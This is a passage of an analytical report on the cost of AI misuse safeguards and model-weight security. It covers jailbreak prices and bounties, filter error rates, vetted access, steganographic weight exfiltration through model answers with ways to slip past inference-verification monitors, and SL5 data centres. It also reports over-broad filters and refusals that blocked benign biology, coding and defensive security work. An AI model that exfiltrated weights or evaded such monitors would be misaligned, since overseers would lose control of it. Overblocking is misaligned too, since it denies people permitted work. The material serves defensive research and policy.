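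The time needed to find a universal jailbreak has not clearly risen since. In spring 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. Before the release of GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours, according to OpenAI's system card as reported by Penligent, a security vendor. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

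An outsider would probably need longer than this. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some defences so that AISI could test the others separately. But whoever finds a universal jailbreak can use it many times or pass it on, so six hours of work may yield thousands of answers.

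FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured the dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak. It combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the cost as about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts their cost above $14,200.

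AISI's success against GPT-5.6 is consistent with this result. FAR.AI tried known techniques, AISI's experts can invent new ones, and OpenAI had fixed the holes AISI reported by the time it released the model. But together the two findings show that a high price for known attacks is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would pay. At an assumed $300 an hour, six hours of expert work cost $1,800.

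Displacement matters here too, as FAR.AI warns, because attackers blocked by one model can switch to another. A strong filter therefore does the most good on abilities that only the filtered model has. If a $58 jailbreak of Grok gives the same help, the stronger filter does little beyond protecting the provider's reputation.

### Paying people to break the filter

Bounty rewards have risen since 2025, when Anthropic's was $15,000. In the campaigns that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the top payment was between $25,000 and $35,000, and attacks that worked on every question earned more than narrow ones. Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks.

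Bounties are cheap because a company pays only when a tester succeeds. If the one serious hole in Anthropic's newest filter had earned the full $35,000, the payment would have come to about $20 for each of the 1,736 hours the testers worked combined. In the second section's discovery-and-repair model, this is a low price for finding holes before an attacker does.

At $20 an hour, though, few of the best people will take part for the money. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in the version with two classifiers, but experts outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence that a filter is strong. Someone who finds a jailbreak could also sell it to criminals, and a bounty attracts a person willing to do that only if it exceeds the criminals' offer.

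Companies also use automated searches to find jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, one measured part of OpenAI's automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent chips, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is $300,000, or between eight and nine top bounties. The estimate excludes the computing that the attacking models used. OpenAI's searchers could read Astra's private reasoning and its safeguard policies, which outsiders can't, and they found new jailbreaks that helped with developing exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in). OpenAI then added defences against them. Four private testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

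### A thousand honest requests for every ten hostile ones

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which ten are attempts at misuse. Its filter catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests.

| | Requests | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest | 999,990 | 1,000 | 998,990 |

The fall in wrongful refusals matters so much because more than 99% of the flagged requests are honest. Perfect detection would stop only half an attempt more on average, while halving the false alarms would spare 500 honest requests from refusal.

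The filter's value depends on the harm it prevents and the cost of a wrong flag. If each wrongly blocked request costs the provider 50 cents in annoyance and lost business, wrong flags among the million requests cost $500, or about $53 for each attempt stopped. That is well worth paying to stop an attack on a hospital, but not to stop a rude poem. If the provider instead banned every flagged customer and lost $200 each time, the cost per attempt stopped would rise to about $21,000.

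Repeated requests make attackers easier to identify. An attacker who sends 20 hostile requests will be flagged about 19 times. If false alarms occur at random, an honest customer who sends 20 requests has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged three or more times. The provider can respond mildly to a single flag and act firmly against accounts that are flagged several times. OpenAI does something like this. It sends accounts that pass certain thresholds for closer review, and may then apply stricter filters, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account.

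Both halves of that calculation have a weakness. A universal jailbreak beats the filter on every request, so the 95% no longer applies and the account may collect no flags. False alarms fall repeatedly on virologists, security staff and others whose honest work resembles an attack, so counting flags makes these people look guiltier.

Tests of Astra show how quickly the mistakes add up for such users. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested Astra's safeguards on harmful and benign biology requests. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed only 95.3% of the benign ones, compared with 99% for Sol. If one biology request in 1,000 were harmful, Astra's safeguards would block about 220 more honest requests than Sol's for each additional harmful one they stopped. The true number may be lower, because real biology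 questions are probably easier to judge than SecureBio's.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this gap exaggerates Astra's advantage against new attacks. OpenAI built the test prompts from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so the older model was bound to do badly. The test also measured the model alone, without the classifiers.

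### Fable 5: three weeks off sale for a minor jailbreak

Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who moves the boundary slightly still reaches only harmless material. In June 2026, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests in biology or cybersecurity instead.

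The wide margin made the model less useful to honest users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93% to 56%. Much of this loss turned out to be avoidable. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the biology diversions by about 85%. When a provider doesn't yet know how attackers will behave, it seems sensible to launch with a wide margin and narrow it over the following months, though this annoys early customers most.

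Anthropic had also hidden one of the filters, so users whose requests it flagged got worse answers without being told. Willison (2026) published Anthropic's apology on his AI blog. In it, Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible filter, so it has to be strong and takes time to build, while a hidden filter can be narrow and makes few mistakes. Anthropic concluded that hiding the filter was "the wrong tradeoff" and began showing users when it diverted their requests.

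The margin did not prevent a much larger loss. Three days after Fable 5 launched on 9 June, the US government put export controls on it. Amazon researchers had got round the model's safeguards, used it to identify several software flaws and obtained code that showed how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

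Anthropic then tested older and weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and every one produced the same exploit code. By this account, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, yet Anthropic's best public model was off sale for almost three weeks because of it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless programming work more often.

Companies and governments had no shared way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The first score limits the others, so a jailbreak that adds nothing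 to what other tools offer rates low however easy it is to use or find. The Amazon finding would probably have rated near zero, and a government using such a scale might have let Anthropic fix it while the model stayed on sale. The draft is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

### Keeping the ability for people the provider knows

Vetted access is a form of relocation to a group where attackers are rarer and easier to identify. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some customers from its classifiers after checking by hand that each organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept its own information secure.

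In April 2026 it went further and kept a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks worldwide. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States given access for safety testing. The restriction weakened when outsiders reached the model, partly through a contractor's employee, as the first section described. It also weakened when AISI found, within weeks, that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the public behind a filter, matched Mythos in AISI's cyberattack tests.

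Anthropic's next models combined filtering with restricted access. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's models for defence. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers divert cyber tasks to the older Opus 4.8, so it does about as well as that model on them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, so security specialists paid double for about the same help.

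OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September with the full filter. It first gave the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. OpenAI planned to widen access afterwards through its Daybreak Blue programme. Organisations apply for their teams, while individuals must prove their identity and switch on extra account security. The extra security matters because a vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

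OpenAI measured how often Astra completed security tasks with and without this access.

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a small program to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system with its owner's permission, to test it | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders often need such a proof to tell which flaws need urgent repair, so ordinary customers have lost a tool that was useful as well as dangerous. OpenAI told Axios that the limits would also stop some legitimate work. Daybreak Blue doesn't remove every limit. In a separate test of more advanced cyber requests, many of them outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even for vetted users.

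Blocking requests has already hindered defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models refused, so the company used an open Chinese model instead. Anyone can download such a model and run it without a filter, so future attackers could use it too.

### What restriction costs, and how long it helps

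OpenAI treats sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so it loses some of the customers it most wants by restricting Astra. The smallest customers lose most, because the cost of vetting them is spread over fewer requests. If vetting an organisation costs a provider $500, that adds half a cent per request for a firm that sends 100,000 requests, and $5 per request for a volunteer who maintains free software and sends 100. Volunteers maintain much of the software that others depend on.

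In an invented example, a new model can find flaws that no other model can, and its provider could sell this ability to everyone behind a filter or only to vetted organisations. Each month, selling to everyone would bring in an extra $2.5 million and let smaller defenders prevent $1.5 million of damage. It would also raise the monthly chance of an attack costing $500 million from 0.4% to 2%, which adds $8 million to the expected loss. Restricting access therefore costs $4 million a month and avoids $8 million of expected harm.

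The sum changes as other models catch up, because an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere isn't stopped.

| Attackers who can get the same help elsewhere | Harm avoided per month | Cost of restriction per month | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | $4 million | Restrict |
| Half | $4 million | $4 million | Either |
| Three quarters | $2 million | $4 million | Sell to all behind a filter |

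In 2026 AISI found that the best open models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A restriction on a new cyber ability may therefore be useful for only about half a year, or less if a rival company sells a similar model sooner, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. After that, continuing the restriction mainly hurts honest users.

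The benefit of the half year depends on how defenders use it. If the vetted companies find flaws in widely used software and its makers publish repairs, everyone who installs the repairs will be safer by the time attackers get the ability. Hospitals that take 471 days to install a repair will still be exposed. Restricting access therefore makes more sense when the provider picks partners who maintain widely used software and helps them move fast.

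The company making the choice doesn't bear all these costs. In the example, restricting access loses it $2.5 million in sales, while most of the $8 million falls on the victims of attacks. If it expected to pay a tenth of that in lawsuits and lost reputation, $800,000 a month, it would earn more by selling to everyone, although restriction would be better for society. Law or public pressure can make restriction more profitable by making the company answer for more of the harm. But if a government reacts to trivial jailbreaks as strongly as to serious ones, the company has reason to block harmless requests that might embarrass it.

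## Copying weights out of a data centre: an experiment with compression and three defences

Vetting customers does not protect against a thief who copies the model itself. But weights are awkward to steal over a network because the file is so large. If a data centre sends out 100 GB a day, a 2,000 GB model takes at least 20 days to leave. If the thief can first shrink the file 16-fold, to 125 GB, that falls to 30 hours.

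In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how far a thief could shrink a model and tested three defences.

### The thief inside the server

In the experiment, the thief has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can read the weights there. The thief can't enter the building with a USB stick, and the owner checks that outgoing traffic looks like ordinary answers. So the thief opens many accounts, sends requests through them, and makes the server hide pieces of the weights in its replies, a technique called steganography. For example, where a sentence could continue equally well with "big" or "large", the choice of word can carry one bit.

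The length of the theft in days is:

(size of the weights × fraction left after compression) ÷ (data each account receives per day × number of accounts × share of that data the thief can use)

Brown and colleagues filled this in for a model like GPT-4, with an assumed 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3,600 GB. They allowed the thief up to 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and up to a tenth of the data that each account receives. With both at their maximum, the formula gives these times:

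| What an account receives per day | Full-size weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The text, the image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding one image a day helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from those that make images and speech, so that only text leaves the language model's servers. This looks like one of their most useful recommendations, and it needs no new research.

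Brown and colleagues also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. With text alone, a thief then has about a 0.25% chance of finishing with the full-size weights and an 83% chance with the compressed ones. If the daily chance of detection were 1%, the 83% would fall to 15%. The model keeps the daily chance of detection fixed however much the thief sends, but they acknowledge that more activity might make detection more likely.

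### How far the weights shrink

Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, and can shrink them to about a quarter of their original size with little loss. They stop there because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly. A thief has to rebuild the model only once, so they can compress it further and use a lot of computing to repair the damage.

Brown and colleagues split each layer of a model into small groups of weights. They found a limited set of typical groups, called a codebook, and replaced each group with the number of its closest match. They recorded the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To rebuild the model, they looked up the groups in the codebooks and trained the result briefly on ordinary text. For the smaller of their two main test models, this training took a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. A model that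 started from random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the recovered ability came from the stolen weights.

The table gives their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column applies each compression ratio to the 2,000 GB example.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score | Theft at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
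| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% | 20 days |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5% | 2.5 days |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9% | 1.4 days |
| | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 48.4% | 0.7 days |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% | 20 days |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5% | 3.8 days |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2% | 2.8 days |
| | 1.5 | 10.7-fold | 48.5% | 1.9 days |

The paper's claim of 16-fold compression with little loss rests on the 1.15-bit row, where the compression is really about 14-fold. Even there, the exam makes the copy look better than it is. The error in predicting ordinary text rose from 3.28 for the original to 3.69 for the copy, so the copy typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability.

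The larger model did worse. At 10.7-fold compression it lost about half of its lead over guessing, and at 5.3-fold the thief's method was no better than an existing one designed for running models cheaply. However, the larger model got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model got, so a thief who trained it more might recover more of the lost performance.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, might shrink 160-fold. The compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully test how well the compressed model worked. If bigger models do compress better, frontier models would be the easiest to steal, so this seems the most important result to check.

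The achievable compression also depends on the weights' original precision. Providers commonly run models at 8 or even 4 bits per weight. If the 2,000 GB file is already at 8 bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks it only sevenfold, and the theft takes 2.9 days. Based on these experiments, a reasonable range for planning is 5-fold to 14-fold compression, with 16-fold as a cautious round number.

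### Limiting what leaves

All these times depend on how much data can leave each day, which the owner can limit. Ryan Greenblatt argued for such a limit in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024). It works even if the thief controls every server behind it. It is fairly simple to enforce, since several independent devices can count the data on one cable, and the owner can use a cable too slow to carry the weights out quickly. Greenblatt gave the idea a 25% chance of cheaply stopping all theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

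The limit still has to let customers' answers through. Greenblatt thought a company's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights. Later estimates are less encouraging. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post from 2026, puts both OpenAI's daily text output and the size of a frontier model at roughly 1 TB (1,000 GB), so a limit alone would delay a thief by about one day. A limit protects a model much better if the model has few users, as when providers offer it only to vetted organisations.

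A thief who used the whole daily limit would leave no room for customers' answers, and someone would soon notice. But the limit has to allow for busy hours, and the thief can use any capacity that customers don't. If customers need 50 GB on an average day and the limit is 100 GB, the thief can send the 125 GB file in two and a half days without delaying many answers.

The owner can also compress the text that its servers send out. Text is easier to compress than weights, especially if the computers on both sides of the limit hold the same weaker model, one whose theft the owner could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each next token, and the server sends only enough data to correct the prediction. A token takes one bit if the weaker model assigned it a probability of 50%, and about ten bits if the probability was one in 1,000, compared with about 17 bits uncompressed.

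Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how well this works on real conversations with chatbots. A general model cut the text to 18% of its size, and models adapted to particular topics cut it to about 10%. Asking the large model to shorten its answers first brought mathematics answers down to about 4%. Applied to the example, these ratios give:

| How the provider sends its answers | Data per day | Full-size weights | Weights compressed 16-fold |
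|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100 GB | 20 days | 1.25 days |
| Compressed with a general model | 18 GB | 111 days | 6.9 days |
| Compressed with topic models | 10 GB | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| Shortened, then compressed | 4 GB | 500 days | 31 days |

The owner can therefore recover much of the time the thief saves through compression. Doing so requires extra computing on every answer, and both sides must calculate exactly the same predictions, because even a tiny rounding difference can garble the rest of the text. Shortened answers may also lose explanations that a customer wanted.

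Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method. A small model attempts a problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and the large model sends back only the answers. Depending on the test, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed and the large model could solve. The method is not ready for customers. On the easier tests, the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and the large model had access to the correct solutions.

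Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic as part of its security. This is an unusual form of hardening because it gives staff time to find the thief but doesn't make a break-in less likely. A 12-day delay therefore does little for a company that would take a month to notice an intruder.

### Making the weights harder to compress

Compression works by finding patterns, so Brown and colleagues tried to remove some. They trained a small model further on its normal goal, with an added penalty for similarity between the rows of its weight tables. This made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress. If the thief's file grew by the same percentage, the 30-hour theft would take one to three hours longer.

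This is also hardening, though a weak form. The one-time training cost is small, but the benefit was noisy, and a different compression method might get around the defence. The same effort spent on compressing answers gains days.

### Shuffling the weights

The owner of a model can change its weights without changing its answers. Some parts of a model depend only on the product of two tables of weights, so the owner can change one table and adjust the other to cancel the effect. For example, doubling one number and halving the other leaves their product the same. If the owner does this on a large scale every hour, a thief who copies the model over 30 hours ends up with pieces from 30 different versions that don't fit together.

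But the thief can undo the shuffle. The product of the two tables never changes, so the thief can use it to put each stolen piece into a standard form. Brown and colleagues tested part of this attack by putting one layer into standard form and placing it in a smaller model, where they recovered its usefulness within tens of training steps. Repairing every layer at once was much harder. They then added noise to the weights, which made the standard form about 50% less accurate but lowered the MMLU score by about 6%. They expect a skilled thief to filter the noise out.

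Compression weakens this defence further. A thief who can keep 125 GB on the compromised machines can store a complete compressed copy and send it out slowly, however often the owner shuffles the original. Storing the uncompressed 2,000 GB unnoticed would be harder.

Shuffling is a loose form of relocation, since the weights stay in the building but their arrangement keeps changing. Security researchers use the term moving-target defence for the general approach of repeatedly changing a system or moving protection between targets. In *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a defender who can protect only one of several targets at a time while an attacker watches the pattern. The time needed to calculate the best pattern can grow exponentially with the number of targets, but they offer a simpler type of strategy that can perform as well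 in some cases. A provider with too few staff to watch every server closely has a similar problem. For weights, shuffling takes few enough resources to use as an extra obstacle, but the owner can't count on it.

### Marking each copy

A forensic watermark can show where a stolen copy came from, though it can't prevent the theft. Brown and colleagues encoded a 128-bit message, recording when and where a copy was in use, by making tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in one layer. An error-correcting code lets the owner read the message even if some of its bits are damaged. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second on one chip, so each server could have its own mark and change it often.

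The mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Errors affected fewer than 3% of the raw bits, and the code recovered the whole message. But the thief in the compression experiment compressed the weights to about one bit each, then trained on a billion tokens. Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against that compression, that much training, or deliberate removal. One obvious way to remove the marks is to steal parts of the same layer from two servers and compare them, since the differences would show which weights carry the marks.

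A watermark is more likely to deter a thief who expects the owner to get hold of the stolen file. Suppose an employee could sell the weights for $5 million, and being identified would be as bad as losing $20 million. If the file has a 40% chance of becoming public, and the watermark would then identify the employee 80% of the time, the expected penalty is $6.4 million, which is more than the employee would gain from the sale. If the buyer is a government that will run the model in secret, the chance of exposure may be only 2%, which would reduce the expected penalty to $320,000.

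The owner has to read the weights to find the watermark, so the mark can't expose a thief who offers only answers from the stolen model. It identifies a server and a time rather than a person, so it helps most when few people could reach that server. It is therefore useful against insiders, business partners who host the model, and companies that might publish a stolen model as their own. Brown and colleagues consider watermarking the most attractive of their three defences because it takes little to implement and is fairly robust. They are right that it takes little to implement, but it offers almost no protection against a state's intelligence service, which is the kind of thief the highest RAND security levels are meant to address.

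### Checking that answers come from the model

A thief who hides data in a model's answers has to change some of the words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect theft from these changes. A model picks among likely next tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, request and seed should pick almost exactly the same tokens. The provider records every request, answer and seed, and an isolated server recalculates a random sample to check for changes.

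Small rounding differences between computers cause mismatches even when nobody is stealing, and a careful thief can hide data among them. For a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity this way. At 0.5%, the 30-hour theft in the example would take 250 days.

Checking an answer is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it, because the server can read the finished answer in one pass instead of producing it token by token. If a check takes a fifth as much computation as an answer, checking 5% of answers adds about 1% to the computing bill. The larger expense is a second system, out of the thief's reach, to keep the records and choose which answers to check.

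The method detects theft but doesn't prevent it. If a thief controlled 10,000 servers and each sent one ten-thousandth of the weights, the whole model could be copied out before anyone read the alert. Limits on outgoing traffic address this by setting a minimum time for the theft. A provider could also hold back each answer until it passes the check, but customers would have to wait.

False alarms were another problem. Rinberg and colleagues did not settle how to combine evidence from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token that Rinberg's method classes as dangerous. Over runs of 250 answers, this rule raised an alarm in nearly every honest run and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. It missed the thief because he used only tokens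 the model rated highly, which the method classed as merely suspicious. It flagged honest runs because rounding errors occasionally produced a less likely token, and even a rare error is almost certain to occur at least once in 250 answers.

Their replacement checks whether each whole answer contains a mismatch at a point where the model had a clear preference, since rounding rarely causes those. Answers with such mismatches raise a running score if they come more often than in honest traffic, and other answers lower it. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 200, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 1% or less, however long the monitoring lasts. The test detected every attack by thieves without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. The false-alarm guarantee holds only while customers' requests and the provider's software stay similar to those used for calibration, so the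 provider may need to measure the honest error rate again after an update.

A thief who knows the seed can do better by changing tokens only where two choices were almost tied. On one model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught this thief after about 85 answers, at a rate of 0.026 bits per token. On another, they failed to catch the thief in 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token.

That rate is still very slow for stealing weights. The compressed 125 GB file contains a trillion bits, so it would need about 33 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, the data centre in the example sends 50 billion tokens a day, so the theft would take nearly two years even if every answer went to the thief. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the thief's bill would be about $830 million, more than ten times the reported cost of training GPT-4. That would meet Brundage's target for weights. The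 thief could use stolen accounts to pass the bill to other people, but those people would notice it. The thief might also get away with a higher rate on that second model, which would shorten the theft.

No practical limit on traffic would protect a small secret. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 8,500 tokens, or roughly 30 answers. The owner has to keep such keys, and customers' private data where possible, off the servers that generate the answers.

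## Security Level 5: the price of resisting the strongest states

Traffic limits and watermarks each deal with one part of a theft, but a government has many other ways to steal a model. It can bribe an engineer, tamper with equipment before delivery, or use software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND therefore defined five levels of protection for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop.

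### Five levels for five kinds of attacker

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try the same trick on everyone | A second proof of identity at login; records of who opened sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; regular testing by outsiders |
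| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled staff | Few people with access, through software that hinders copying; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except when serving customers; eight layers |

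Each security level includes everything in the levels below it, and RAND found that cost and effort rise sharply from one to the next. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, compare the opponent at Security Level 5 to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation.

More layers help because a thief has to get through all of them. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of beating any one layer. If the layers are independent, its chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, 6% with four, and 0.4% with eight. But if there is also a 5% chance that it recruits someone who can switch off all eight, its overall chance is more than 5%, and a ninth layer would hardly help. Much of SL5 therefore concerns what a single trusted person can do.

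RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

### A network with no way out

Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with about 100 specialists, including security staff from AI companies. Their document is a first draft and mainly covers the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

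Under the draft, a company trains and studies its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves" inside that network. Only code that the company has tested and digitally signed can run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI models can try out new code on confined machines elsewhere in the closed network.

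Each enclave occupies a single site, and a physical limit restricts how much data can leave it. Sending a large model to another site under this limit could take weeks, so staff would carry it there on encrypted drives. That works for occasional transfers, but training one model across several sites requires constant data exchange, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be impossible under the limit.

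The rooms have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, as far as safety codes allow, no windows. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. The chips should keep data encrypted everywhere outside the chip, so that even the computer housing it can't read the data. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully do this, and AI companies have to press chip makers for such features years in advance.

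Two of the remaining problems have no proven solution. Outside data can carry hidden instructions or poisoned examples, and nobody can reliably detect those planted by a skilled attacker. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Customers can't reach the closed network, so a company that put its best model there would give up selling it. The lost sales may cost more than the building. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose model may be worth more for internal work than as a product. For a company that still depends on sales of its best model, this version of SL5 would be very expensive.

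### A sealed building that still answers questions

A company or government may need to use a model from outside the building that protects it. RAND wrote in 2024 that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 data center that engineers could start building today with proven technology, but it would only run finished models, not train them.

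The design divides the building's systems into strictly separate parts, so that an intruder in one doesn't automatically reach the next. Data travels between the parts through diodes, which are links that physically carry it in one direction only. For example, a link might have a light transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder can't send weights back along a link that only brings requests in. Answers still have to leave by some route, and that route would be the obvious place for a traffic limit.

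For the most sensitive components, engineers use formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design meets its specification. They keep each component small because a simple device is much easier to verify than a general-purpose computer. A proof doesn't rule out a mistake in the specification or a factory building something different from the design.

In these buildings, the software stays fixed, few people can enter, and connections to the outside are limited. An attacker has little chance to slip in a malicious update, but a flaw may also remain for a long time. An ordinary provider, by contrast, can patch a classifier for every customer the same day. RAND recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would suit a government that asks a model a modest number of important questions much better than a company that sells a chatbot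 to millions.

### Tens of billions, and a larger unknown

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. The American government would own them, and companies would help run them, as they do at some national laboratories. Nevo gives no breakdown, and a large AI data centre costs billions even without special protection, so it isn't clear how much of the money would pay for security.

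*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that building security in at the start is simpler and cheaper, and that some features can't be added later. It doesn't estimate the cost of either approach. If, for example, protection cost $1 billion to include in a new site and $4 billion to add to a finished one, building it in would pay if the chance of ever needing it were above one in four. Companies are planning hundreds of billions of dollars of construction a year, so the sites being built now will determine many of these costs for a long time.

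Slower research may cost more than the buildings, but nobody has a good estimate of that cost. If a company gets $10 billion a year of value from its research, a 10% slowdown costs $5 billion over five years and a 50% slowdown costs $25 billion. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the effect on productivity.

In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) explained why government security methods would slow AI companies so much. Many of their technical staff are not American citizens, and government clearances take too long. Splitting knowledge into compartments, as secret programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The later draft partly addresses this by allowing remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, to join the closed network over encrypted links if they meet the same building rules.

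Protecting research ideas would disrupt people's lives more. Keeping those ideas from the most capable states could mean limits on remote work, travel and communication, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues. The paper leaves each company to decide which ideas are worth those limits.

False alarms cost money too. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that lost computing time complicates the response to an incident. If a training cluster costs $5 million a day, stopping it for three days to investigate costs $15 million, and managers will be tempted to let it run.

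### Why companies spend too little

A stolen model can hurt people who never dealt with the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a future war. The weakness doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it.

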